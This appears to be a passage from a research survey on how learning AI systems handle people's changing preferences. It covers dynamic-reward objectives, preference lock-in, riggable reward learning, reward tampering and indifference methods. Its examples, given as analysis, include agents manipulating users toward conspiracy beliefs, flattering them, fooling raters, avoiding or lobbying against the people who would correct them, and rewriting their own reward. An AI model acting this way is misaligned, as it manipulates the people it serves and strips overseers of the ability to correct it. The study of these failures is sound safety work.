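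If the update produced a new reward model, the developer can freeze it, train a fresh policy on it and ask people to judge its answers. The reward model's scores aren't enough, since they can rise while the answers get worse. McKinney and colleagues trained five new policies on each of ten reward models for every setting in their running task. That many runs would be very expensive with a large language model, though a few runs with a smaller one might catch the worst errors. A developer could test written notes similarly, by giving them to a different language model and checking whether it serves the user equally well.

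## Deciding whose wishes count when a person changes

An assistant that tracked its user's wishes perfectly would still need a rule for what to do when earlier and later wishes conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. More data about what Alice wanted then or wants now wouldn't determine which request the assistant should follow.

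The choice is harder if the assistant helped cause the change. Suppose a developer trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging healthy habits. The assistant then supports her unhealthy eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. But the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified and called this manipulation.

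### How much people change on their own

People also change their minds about serious matters without any influence from AI. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, participants changed their answers to these repeated choices 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

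The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the instability is probably noise, since a person who answers partly at random will give inconsistent answers, and the model fitted to them will differ each time. Networks trained on a person's own answers made mistakes 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

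People whose repeated answers were stable tended to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have grown tired and stopped weighing everything, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should follow their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

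### A decision process in which the reward can change

Carroll and colleagues study these conflicts with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step, has one fixed reward function. The dynamic version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
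- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the person move to states s′ and θ′ after action a
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ

In the original assistance game, θ is hidden but fixed. Here it can change, including through the system's own actions. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows every reward function and how the person moves between them. No real system knows this, but the assumption shows that the conflict would remain even if one did.

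They doubt that a person has a single true reward that covers all their past and future selves, or that a system could find it if it existed. So they take a person's reward function at a given moment to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at that moment. Each reward function can score events that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, someone sober can have a view about what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk.

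Sometimes one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer has to choose an objective that determines which reward functions count. Treating the person's cognitive state as part of the world doesn't remove this choice, because the designer still has to decide which state's reward function to use for scoring each step.

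The model defines influence by comparison with a system that always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | inaction)

where H is the number of steps. The right-hand side is the *natural reward evolution*, the way the person would have changed without the system. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition includes accidental side effects, and it covers good influence as well as bad, so a successful language tutor influences its students.

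"Doing nothing" can be hard to define. A recommender system, for example, has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the inactive option, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, while doing nothing keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores each step −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and 10 if it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores each step 100 if it shows them and −100 if it does nothing. The table shows the totals over ten steps when Bob starts in his natural state.

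| What the system does | Bob's own score at each step, added up | Score from natural Bob throughout | Score from conspiracy-theorist Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The 800 is −100 for the first step, when Bob still objects, plus 100 for each of the other nine. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and would do so over any period longer than two steps.

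One could object that Bob would have scored the first step much lower than −100 if he really hated the idea. Carroll and colleagues answer that conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his scores, and the two would outbid each other forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points are worth the same from either version of Bob, which philosophers dispute.

Influence of this kind is realistic, though it can also work in the opposite direction. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

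Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep every number the same. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and would want the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired. Many people would say the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no objective that depends only on the numbers can give both answers.

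The argument works because the model leaves out facts that matter, such as whether the system deceived Bob or whether Diana signed up for a trainer. A designer could record some of these facts, but Carroll and colleagues argue that including everything relevant would be very hard, especially for a system that operates in many areas of life.

### Eight objectives

The table compares eight objectives a designer might choose. The third column shows what the best policy under each objective does when Bob starts in his natural state.

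| Objective | What it rewards | Effect on Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each step, as the person judges it at that step | Converts him, if the system plans at least three steps ahead | It rewards moving people into states in which they give higher scores |
| Final | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Converts him, even with only one step | It ignores the objections of all earlier selves |
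| Initial | Every step, as the person judges it at the start | Leaves him alone | It locks in the starting wishes and can make later selves unhappy |
| Natural-shift | Each step, as the person would have judged it by then without the system | Leaves him alone | It gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still push them into changes they regret |
| Constrained | The same as real-time, but only for policies that leave the person's natural changes as they were | Leaves him alone | It rules out beneficial influence and often permits little except inaction |
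| Myopic | Only the next step, as the person judges it now | Leaves him alone | The system can't plan, and may still exploit people for immediate gains |
| Privileged | Every step, as judged by one reward function that the designer picks | Depends on the designer's pick | The designer has to know which reward function is right |
| Unambiguously desirable | Policies that every possible self rates at least as highly as inaction, leaving no further improvement that would harm none of them | Leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

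Several existing methods resemble objectives in this table. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual training for chat assistants is closer to the final objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it has already influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest this helps explain why chat assistants flatter people or hide information from them. These comparisons are approximate, and chat assistant training can also count as myopic if the developer optimises one answer at a time.

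The last objective requires a policy π to satisfy

expected score of π under R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction under R_θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one that can't be made better for one self without making it worse for another. The test would permit a reminder that every version of Alice welcomes. It rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories, but also nudging Diana, because her tired self objects.

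Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise this objective because inaction always passes the test, so the system would often do nothing. The worry is fair in domains where a person's selves disagree, but the second requirement rules out inaction whenever another policy is better for some selves and worse for none.

### Why the starting wishes can lock in

Under the initial objective, a system can't raise its score by changing the standard that scores it, so this objective may seem the safest of the eight. It suits Bob when he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system will draw him back in, against his current wishes. Optimisation directly produces this preference lock-in, whereas in the tracking model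 of Tomašev and colleagues, lock-in is a side effect of the assistant's slow average of its user's past values.

A two-phase system, which stops learning before it acts, can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have started to question them without the chatbot.

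Regularly retraining the reward model may not solve the problem. The system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, so when the developer asks him for new ratings, he again gives 100 to conspiracy theories and −100 to their absence. The new reward model matches the old one, and the developer might take this as evidence that Bob's preferences are stable.

In Bob's case, a developer could break the cycle by switching the system off for one step before collecting the ratings, because Bob returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. Real people may take much longer to change back, or may never do so. There is some evidence that a break can matter. In a randomised study cited by Kanwal and Tran, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

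An assistant that optimizes the initial objective can also push people away from their starting state. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing poetry, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet he hates it, and his own score falls to −10 per step. The best policy under the initial objective is still to keep him writing, because that objective uses his original preferences. The assistant also pushes him into poetry under the natural-shift and myopic objectives, but leaves him alone under the real-time objective.

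### What a shorter planning horizon changes

If the trouble comes from systems that plan to change people, a designer could limit how far ahead they plan. This helps with Bob. Compared with doing nothing, showing him conspiracy theories loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later step, so it takes two later steps to make up the loss. A system that plans only two steps ahead, counting the first, will therefore leave him alone.

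Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases where the person has two possible reward functions and influence can't be undone. If the person would give a higher average score per step after the change than the system could ever earn without it, influence is optimal under the real-time objective once the horizon is long enough, because the one-time loss of reward from causing the change matters less as the number of later steps grows.

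A short horizon also prevents kinds of influence that take more steps than the system plans for, including both slow manipulation and patient teaching. It can also cause the system to overlook the later harm from influence that works immediately. For example, clickbait gets a high score today but makes users distrust the site later, so a recommender that plans one step ahead serves it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon might also let the system find ways to make people addicted.

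Lengthening the planning horizon can make influence optimal and then make it suboptimal again. In one constructed example, influence first becomes possible at a horizon of 2 steps, but it is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. The person's scores decline after the change, so influence is no longer optimal for a system that plans 16 steps ahead. A designer who tests a few horizons and finds no manipulation can't assume that the horizons in between are safe.

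### Lock-in across a whole population

A similar loop could affect many people at once, because developers train language models on what people write, and people form their views partly by talking to language models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually entrench false beliefs across a population. They support this with a theorem, simulations and data from real conversations.

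In the theorem, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone makes noisy measurements of their own. At each step, the AI combines the people's estimates with its own evidence, giving each person's estimate a weight of λ₁ compared with its own. Each person then does the same with the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of λ₂. Neither side allows for the fact that it is partly hearing its own opinion repeated back. The outcome depends on

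(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is at most 1, the estimates converge on the truth. If it is above 1, they almost surely never do.

Each round trip from the AI to the people and back multiplies the repeated confidence by this number. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the number is 4, so the repeated confidence grows about a millionfold in ten round trips. Meanwhile, everyone gains only one real measurement per step. The errors in the earliest measurements soon count for so much that no later evidence can correct them.

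Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, it requires only weights above 0.1. But this assumes the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of people grows. If the AI treated all its users together as one source, with λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), the number would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The theorem also concerns a question with a right answer, so it applies only indirectly to tastes and values.

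In the simulations, a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that could see everyone's opinions, summarised them and broadcast the summary. The simulated people, who had been assigned a level of trust in the authority, then revised their views. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

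This is weak evidence about real people. The agents had instructions to consult the authority and update their opinions, and they received no new facts that could have led them to disagree with it. The language model's leanings may also explain part of the result. On one topic, the average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9, while simple averaging would have kept it near 0.5.

The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 chats between 167,000 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

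Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for factors such as language and time. Variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). A new version may also differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. For example, it may be better at certain tasks, which could change what people ask. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occur and call their evidence preliminary.

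The data therefore give some reason to think that new versions narrow what people write about, but little reason to attribute this to a feedback loop. They also can't show lock-in, since a drop in variety may be temporary. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern that influence instead of trying to remove it. They describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's craving for a burger and her commitment to her health can both be real at the same moment. The system should improve the person's estimated well-being within five constraints:

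- *Inner coherence*: it should not create too much conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: it should not change the person's preferences too much or too quickly.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

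Kanwal and Tran represent a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, so epistemic integrity helps with the puzzle of Bob and Diana. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not affect Diana's beliefs. The two cases can therefore get different answers even though their scores are identical.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective, since a system could pass by changing the person who looks back. Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. It compares the person's average preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

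Δ(t) = distance between the average θ(t) under π and the average θ(t) under π₀

The designer sets one limit on Δ at each step and another on its total. But Δ is based on averages, so it can miss large changes. If a political chatbot is equally likely to push a moderate user to either extreme, the average stays in the middle and Δ is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole distributions, so it would include this influence.

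The baseline is also a moral choice. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with inaction. If the baseline were a human trainer, nudging Diana would be within the limits. They add that inaction is a poor baseline when someone's current path involves harm, such as addiction.

The proposal leaves a lot undecided, including how to separate the layers, measure the distances and set the limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and present no experiments. The designer still has to make the moral choices that their framework makes explicit.

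### Weighing past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers the same question for people making decisions about their own lives. He argues, as Tomašev and colleagues summarise his view, that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of what their past, present and expected future selves value. Under this view, Alice's assistant should weigh both of her requests and what she is likely to think later.

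The answer then depends on the weights. Suppose a designer gives natural Bob a weight of w and conspiracy-theorist Bob a weight of 1 − w. Over the ten steps in the table above, the weighted scores are

showing conspiracy theories: −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w)

doing nothing: 100w − 1,000(1 − w)

Doing nothing is better only if w is above about 0.65. With equal weights, the system would convert Bob. Diana's numbers are the same, so the system would nudge her at any w below the same threshold. To protect Bob and still help Diana, the designer has to choose different weights for them, based on something other than these numbers.

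A designer might give no weight to selves who would exist only because of the system. This protects Bob, but it also excludes the energised Diana, who would emerge only because of the trainer's nudges. Tomašev and colleagues also cite L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people and what they care about. An assistant that holds people to their current values could prevent them from having such experiences. The parent who took up cooking, for example, might never have started if the household assistant had kept dinner as quick as the family once wanted.

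### The case for present wishes, and for exceptions

The assistant has good reason to follow what a person wants now. The present Alice will eat the meal or go without it, and unlike her past self, she can explain herself, answer questions and change her mind again. If the assistant overrules her, somebody has to decide which of her selves has the better judgement, and a company that makes this decision for millions of users will sometimes be wrong.

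Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, defends the related view that, for the sake of autonomy, people should define their own preferences and systems should keep learning them as they evolve. Gârbacea concedes that this could cause value lock-in and psychological manipulation, but considers these risks manageable if some safety limits apply to everyone. The argument is mainly against averaging different people's preferences, so it only partly supports giving a person's present wishes priority over their past ones.

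Bob's case is a weaker objection to this view than it first seems. The harm comes from a system that plans to satisfy wishes Bob doesn't have yet. A system that does what he wants today wouldn't push conspiracy theories on him, because he doesn't want them today. This distinction is easy to lose in practice, because training on long-term engagement rewards maximising future satisfaction rather than obeying present wishes.

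Earlier wishes should count heavily when the person meant them to bind a later self. Alice made her first request because she expected to be tempted, so it is useless to her if the assistant drops it the first time she is. Later wishes should also count heavily when the person has learned something in the meantime, such as Alice hearing from her doctor that an occasional burger is fine. Neither rule always holds, because people also make rash promises and come to believe things that are false.

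Asking the person about the change itself would often help. When Alice first asks the assistant to refuse, it could ask her how long the rule should last and what she would have to do to cancel it, such as confirming the next morning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such wishes directly, because its reward functions score what happens at each step and not the change from one reward function to another. Asking would settle many ordinary cases, but not those in which the person never expected to change.

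It also wouldn't settle cases in which the assistant caused the change, because Alice's approval may be part of what the assistant changed. To detect its influence, the assistant would need to know what she would have wanted without it, which nobody can observe. A developer could compare users who have the assistant with similar people who don't, but this would show only the average effect, not whether Alice would have asked for the burger anyway.

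## Keeping the system from steering what it learns

A continual learner's actions affect the evidence it receives, so a system that tries to score as well as possible on the reward it infers has an incentive to look for evidence of a reward that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as people's feedback becoming a target for optimisation.

Ordinary training can already produce a crude version of this. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot trained to grasp objects using the judgements of people who watched pairs of video clips and picked the one that looked closer to the goal. They saw the robot from only one angle, and it learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. This misled the raters but didn't change what they wanted. Training reinforces whatever people rate highly, so the robot didn't need to plan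 to deceive anyone, but a system that can plan could search for such shortcuts.

### One learning rule, three kinds of process

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child scores 10 with the banker reward and 1 with the doctor reward. A child who only wants a high score would like to hear "banker". Whether the child can arrange that depends on what the child believes the parents will say.

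| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

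A learning process is *riggable* if its expected result depends on what the learner chooses to do. In the last row, the child expects 10 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so they ask the mother. The child has already chosen a career by choosing whom to ask, so her answer tells them nothing new.

A learning process is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same whatever the learner does. With either of the other two beliefs, the child expects 5.5 whichever parent they ask.

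A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward is a fact about the world that the learner's actions can reveal but not change. This holds if the parents share one opinion. It fails if they answer independently, because when they disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career, even though the child can't tell in advance which choice leads to which career.

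In formulas, let h be a complete history, π a policy, and P(r | h) the probability that the learning process gives to reward function r after history h. The learner looks for the policy with the highest

value(π) = Σₕ P(h | π) × Σᵣ P(r | h) × r(h)

The history matters twice here. It is what the reward function scores, and it also determines which reward function does the scoring. The process is unriggable if the average reward function

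Σₕ P(h | π) × Σᵣ P(r | h) × r

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. It is uninfluenceable if some rule P(r | μ) assigns rewards to possible worlds μ so that

P(r | h) = Σ_μ P(r | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history then matters only as evidence about which world the learner is in, as in ordinary Bayesian updating.

No such rule exists for the parents who answer independently. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother is certain of the banker reward, so the rule must assign that reward to every world in which she says it, including this one. By the same reasoning, the father's answer requires the rule to assign this world the doctor reward, and it can't assign both.

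In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests comparing the effect of the learner's choices on the reward to the effect of a treatment. The effect is zero in every individual case if the learning process is uninfluenceable, and zero on average if it is unriggable.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, relates unriggability to the rule of evidence that a learner's average posterior, calculated before it looks, must equal its prior. Someone who looks at a tossed coin becomes certain of heads or tails, but the average probability of heads is still 50%, the same as for someone who doesn't look. Someone who turns the coin to heads breaks the rule, because the average is no longer 50%.

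Procedures that look sensible can break it too. In the post's example, an AI consults two guards, one of whom lies, to find out whether people want cake or death. It accepts a guard's answer as true once it is 99% sure that the guard is honest. Suppose it is 98% sure that one guard is honest, expects that guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. Its best policy is to stop investigating, or to force the guard to say "death" before it crosses the 99% threshold. An assistant that treats a preference as settled after a fixed number of confirmations could have the same flaw.

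### What a riggable learner gives up

A policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is sure to do better under every reward function that the process could select. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now loses the child a point. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 they would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is a point worse under both the banker reward and the doctor reward.

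Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows its best policy. They also prove that for any riggable process, changing the reward functions while keeping the structure the same can produce a case where the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore avoid this problem with its current reward functions, but its structure doesn't guarantee that.

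The incentive to rig can be small. In the career example, the gain from asking the mother instead of the father is

9 × [P(mother "banker", father "doctor") − P(mother "doctor", father "banker")]

If the two kinds of disagreement differ in probability by one percentage point, the gain is 0.09, and a slightly longer walk to the mother would outweigh it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for "almost unriggable" processes that are easier to specify and modify. This seems reasonable when the possible rewards are about equally easy to satisfy, but the more they differ in this respect, the more the system gains from each percentage point.

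### Why unriggability is not enough

In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its reward is 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the program can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that if it plays white, it is rewarded when black wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap the rewards and then lose.

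*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a follow-up post, points out that unriggability is also fragile, because it depends on the two kinds of disagreement being exactly equally likely. Suppose a child whose parents answer independently finds the mother's diary and now thinks she is 80% likely to say "banker". Asking her is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents had a shared opinion, the diary would change what the child expects from both of them equally. A system that observes a family for years will keep finding evidence like the diary.

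Despite this, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart gives the same probabilities for what the learner will observe and the same average reward after every history, so the best policy is the same. The follow-up post imagines a ghost that has one opinion about the child's career and takes over whichever parent the child asks. The child would get each answer with the same probability as with two independent parents.

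Equivalence to an uninfluenceable process does not guarantee sensible rewards or good behavior. For the original four combinations of answers, the paper's counterpart sets the reward to 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker", and to half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward if they disagree. Averaged over the worlds in which the mother says "banker", this gives the banker reward. But when both parents would say "banker", the child is penalized for doing well as a doctor, which neither parent advised. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and the best policy there is still to swap the rewards and lose.

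### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas on a four-by-three grid. The agent can step up to collect money, which earns 10 under the banker reward, or down to collect a stethoscope, which earns 1 under the doctor reward. Each turn subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function, and until then it counts half of each reward.

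They compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which uses the reward it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother. They treated her answer as correct throughout. The agents learned by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each setting.

| What the agent expects | Best policy for the standard agent | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
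|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Parents answer independently | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the agent already knows what the mother will say. But under its rule, it gets the full banker reward only after she has said it, so it spends four extra turns asking her. Going straight to the money would be better under both rewards, so the agent is certain to lose reward by asking.

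The second setting is more worrying. If the agent doesn't ask, it keeps its half share of the banker reward and expects ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asks the father, it has to fetch the stethoscope and expects only 0.7. It therefore avoids a question whose answer it knows, and ends up with something nobody wanted. A dinner assistant might likewise never ask whether a family still wants quick meals, as long as the ambiguity lets it keep ordering them.

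In the third setting, the process is unriggable, and the agent asks whichever parent is more convenient. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong item and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

These experiments show that a standard learning algorithm finds such policies without being specially set up to do so. The whole problem has only 36 states, so they can't show how often a real assistant would have the opportunity to use such a policy. The true scores also depend on treating the mother as the authority. If the father were the authority instead, the standard agent's policy in the third setting would have been right.

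### Learning what people would have said

The counterfactual agent, which Armstrong and colleagues describe using a reward written in an envelope, illustrates a general remedy. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward and put it in. This doesn't help if it must instead maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, because the reward it writes gives no information about what would otherwise have been there.

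For any learning process and any default policy π₀, such as staying switched off, the remedy assigns rewards to worlds by

P(r | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) × P(r | h)

This is uninfluenceable because the right-hand side doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. The designer has to choose the default policy, and that choice can determine whose answer counts, as it did with the two parents. The designer also has to define the original process precisely, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The system has to predict how people would have responded to a policy it isn't following, which gets harder the longer they have lived with the system.

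*'Indifference' Methods for Managing Agent Rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes this remedy and another that needs no default policy. The second remedy treats events that the agent can bias as information about underlying events that it can't. For example, a family's "yes" to a leading question is only weak evidence of what they want. This again requires a good human model, one that covers how people answer when the system has influenced them.

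Uninfluenceable learning also allows some kinds of manipulation. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, the researcher Koen Holtman imagines a reward function that counts how often a teacher smiles. If the agent's actions can't affect the probability of that reward function, the learning process is unriggable, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. Holtman thinks this line of mathematics is probably a dead end unless it adds constraints that keep the teacher's state of mind out of the agent's plans. Since a system can learn its reward function properly and still end up with a bad one, the criticism seems strongest against anyone who treats uninfluenceability as sufficient for safety. Holtman still considers uninfluenceability desirable.

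### Why run-time correction makes a process riggable

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process which people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". People decide whether to intervene based partly on what they see, and the system affects what they see. Suppose a family will switch its assistant from "quick" to "home-cooked" if they find uneaten ready meals in the fridge. If the assistant throws the leftovers away, the switch becomes less likely, so its expected reward function depends on its actions. To make the process unriggable, the designers would have to work out beforehand what every observation implies about the reward, but people need run-time correction most when the designers got something wrong.

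An assistance game may avoid this, because the person's reward is fixed and the machine only learns about it. In an exchange recorded in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah argues that the best policy in an assistance game won't rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior. Armstrong agrees if the prior and the updates concern things the AI can't influence, but warns that many processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, a system that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on whatever its programmer says appears to have a prior and an update rule, but it can pressure the programmer. The distinction matters in practice because a system that treats the user's last instruction as the new reward is much easier to build than one that treats it as fallible evidence.

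*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses how different designs respond to correction. In its example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also alter its reward function by stepping on certain squares. The table gives the best policy under each design.

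| Design | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Alters its reward function to favour both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its current reward and plans for the effects of a correction | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its current reward and ignores the possibility of a correction | Neither avoids the user nor alters the reward function, and collects diamonds once corrected |
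| Treats the user's input as evidence of the true reward | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Uses the reward it would have had under a safe default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last two designs are uninfluenceable and have the advantage of preparing for a correction before it arrives. But Everitt and colleagues note that both may give an agent a strong enough incentive to get information that it uses unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Both can also lead the agent to ignore real corrections. This happens in the evidence-based design if the agent's model of the human implies that the correction is uninformative, and in the counterfactual design if people wouldn't have made the correction under the default policy.

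That second failure could be common, since many corrections respond to what the system has just done. Suppose an assistant starts buying fish every day, and the family tells it to stop. If the default policy was to buy nothing, the family would never have given that instruction, so the counterfactual design may disregard it.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining two of the designs. The system learns in an uninfluenceable way, but when it plans, it ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process, so it has no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning goes wrong, people can replace it with a rule that always outputs the reward they have set, as the family could do to stop the fish. This seems the most practical answer to the conflict, because the system can't rig everyday evidence and people can still correct mistakes that the designers didn't foresee.

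### Removing the profit from steering

The override relies on *indifference*, which means arranging the system's objective so that it gains nothing by affecting whether or when people change its reward. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, works this out for an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. When they do, the agent receives a one-off balancing payment:

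payment = expected future score under the old reward − expected future score under the new reward

In Holtman's example, the agent runs a car factory that can build ten cars per step. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car earns 1. After six steps, people decide they prefer electric cars and change the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can delay this change by building only nine petrol cars in a step and using the remaining resources to lobby. Lobbying reduces the points earned in that step from 20 to 18, but each step of delay gains 10 points, because the factory earns 20 points per step before the change and 10 after it. The agent therefore earns more by lobbying if each lobbying step delays the change by more than about a fifth of a step.

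In simulations of 25 steps, an agent without the balancing payment lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and at the highest levels of influence people never changed the reward. With the payment, the agent never lobbied. For example, if the reward changes with ten steps left, the agent would have earned 200 points under the old reward and will earn 100 under the new one. The payment covers the 100-point difference, so the agent has no reason to prefer either reward.

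The drawback of indifference is that the agent plans as if its current reward will last forever. Holtman notes that it might dismantle equipment it doesn't need for the current reward, which in the factory could include equipment it will later need to make electric cars. It might also take the input terminal apart for spare parts. Holtman says that in some cases the method only partly suppresses the incentive to manipulate people. It also doesn't stop people from making a bad change, such as switching back to petrol cars.

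### A test with neural networks

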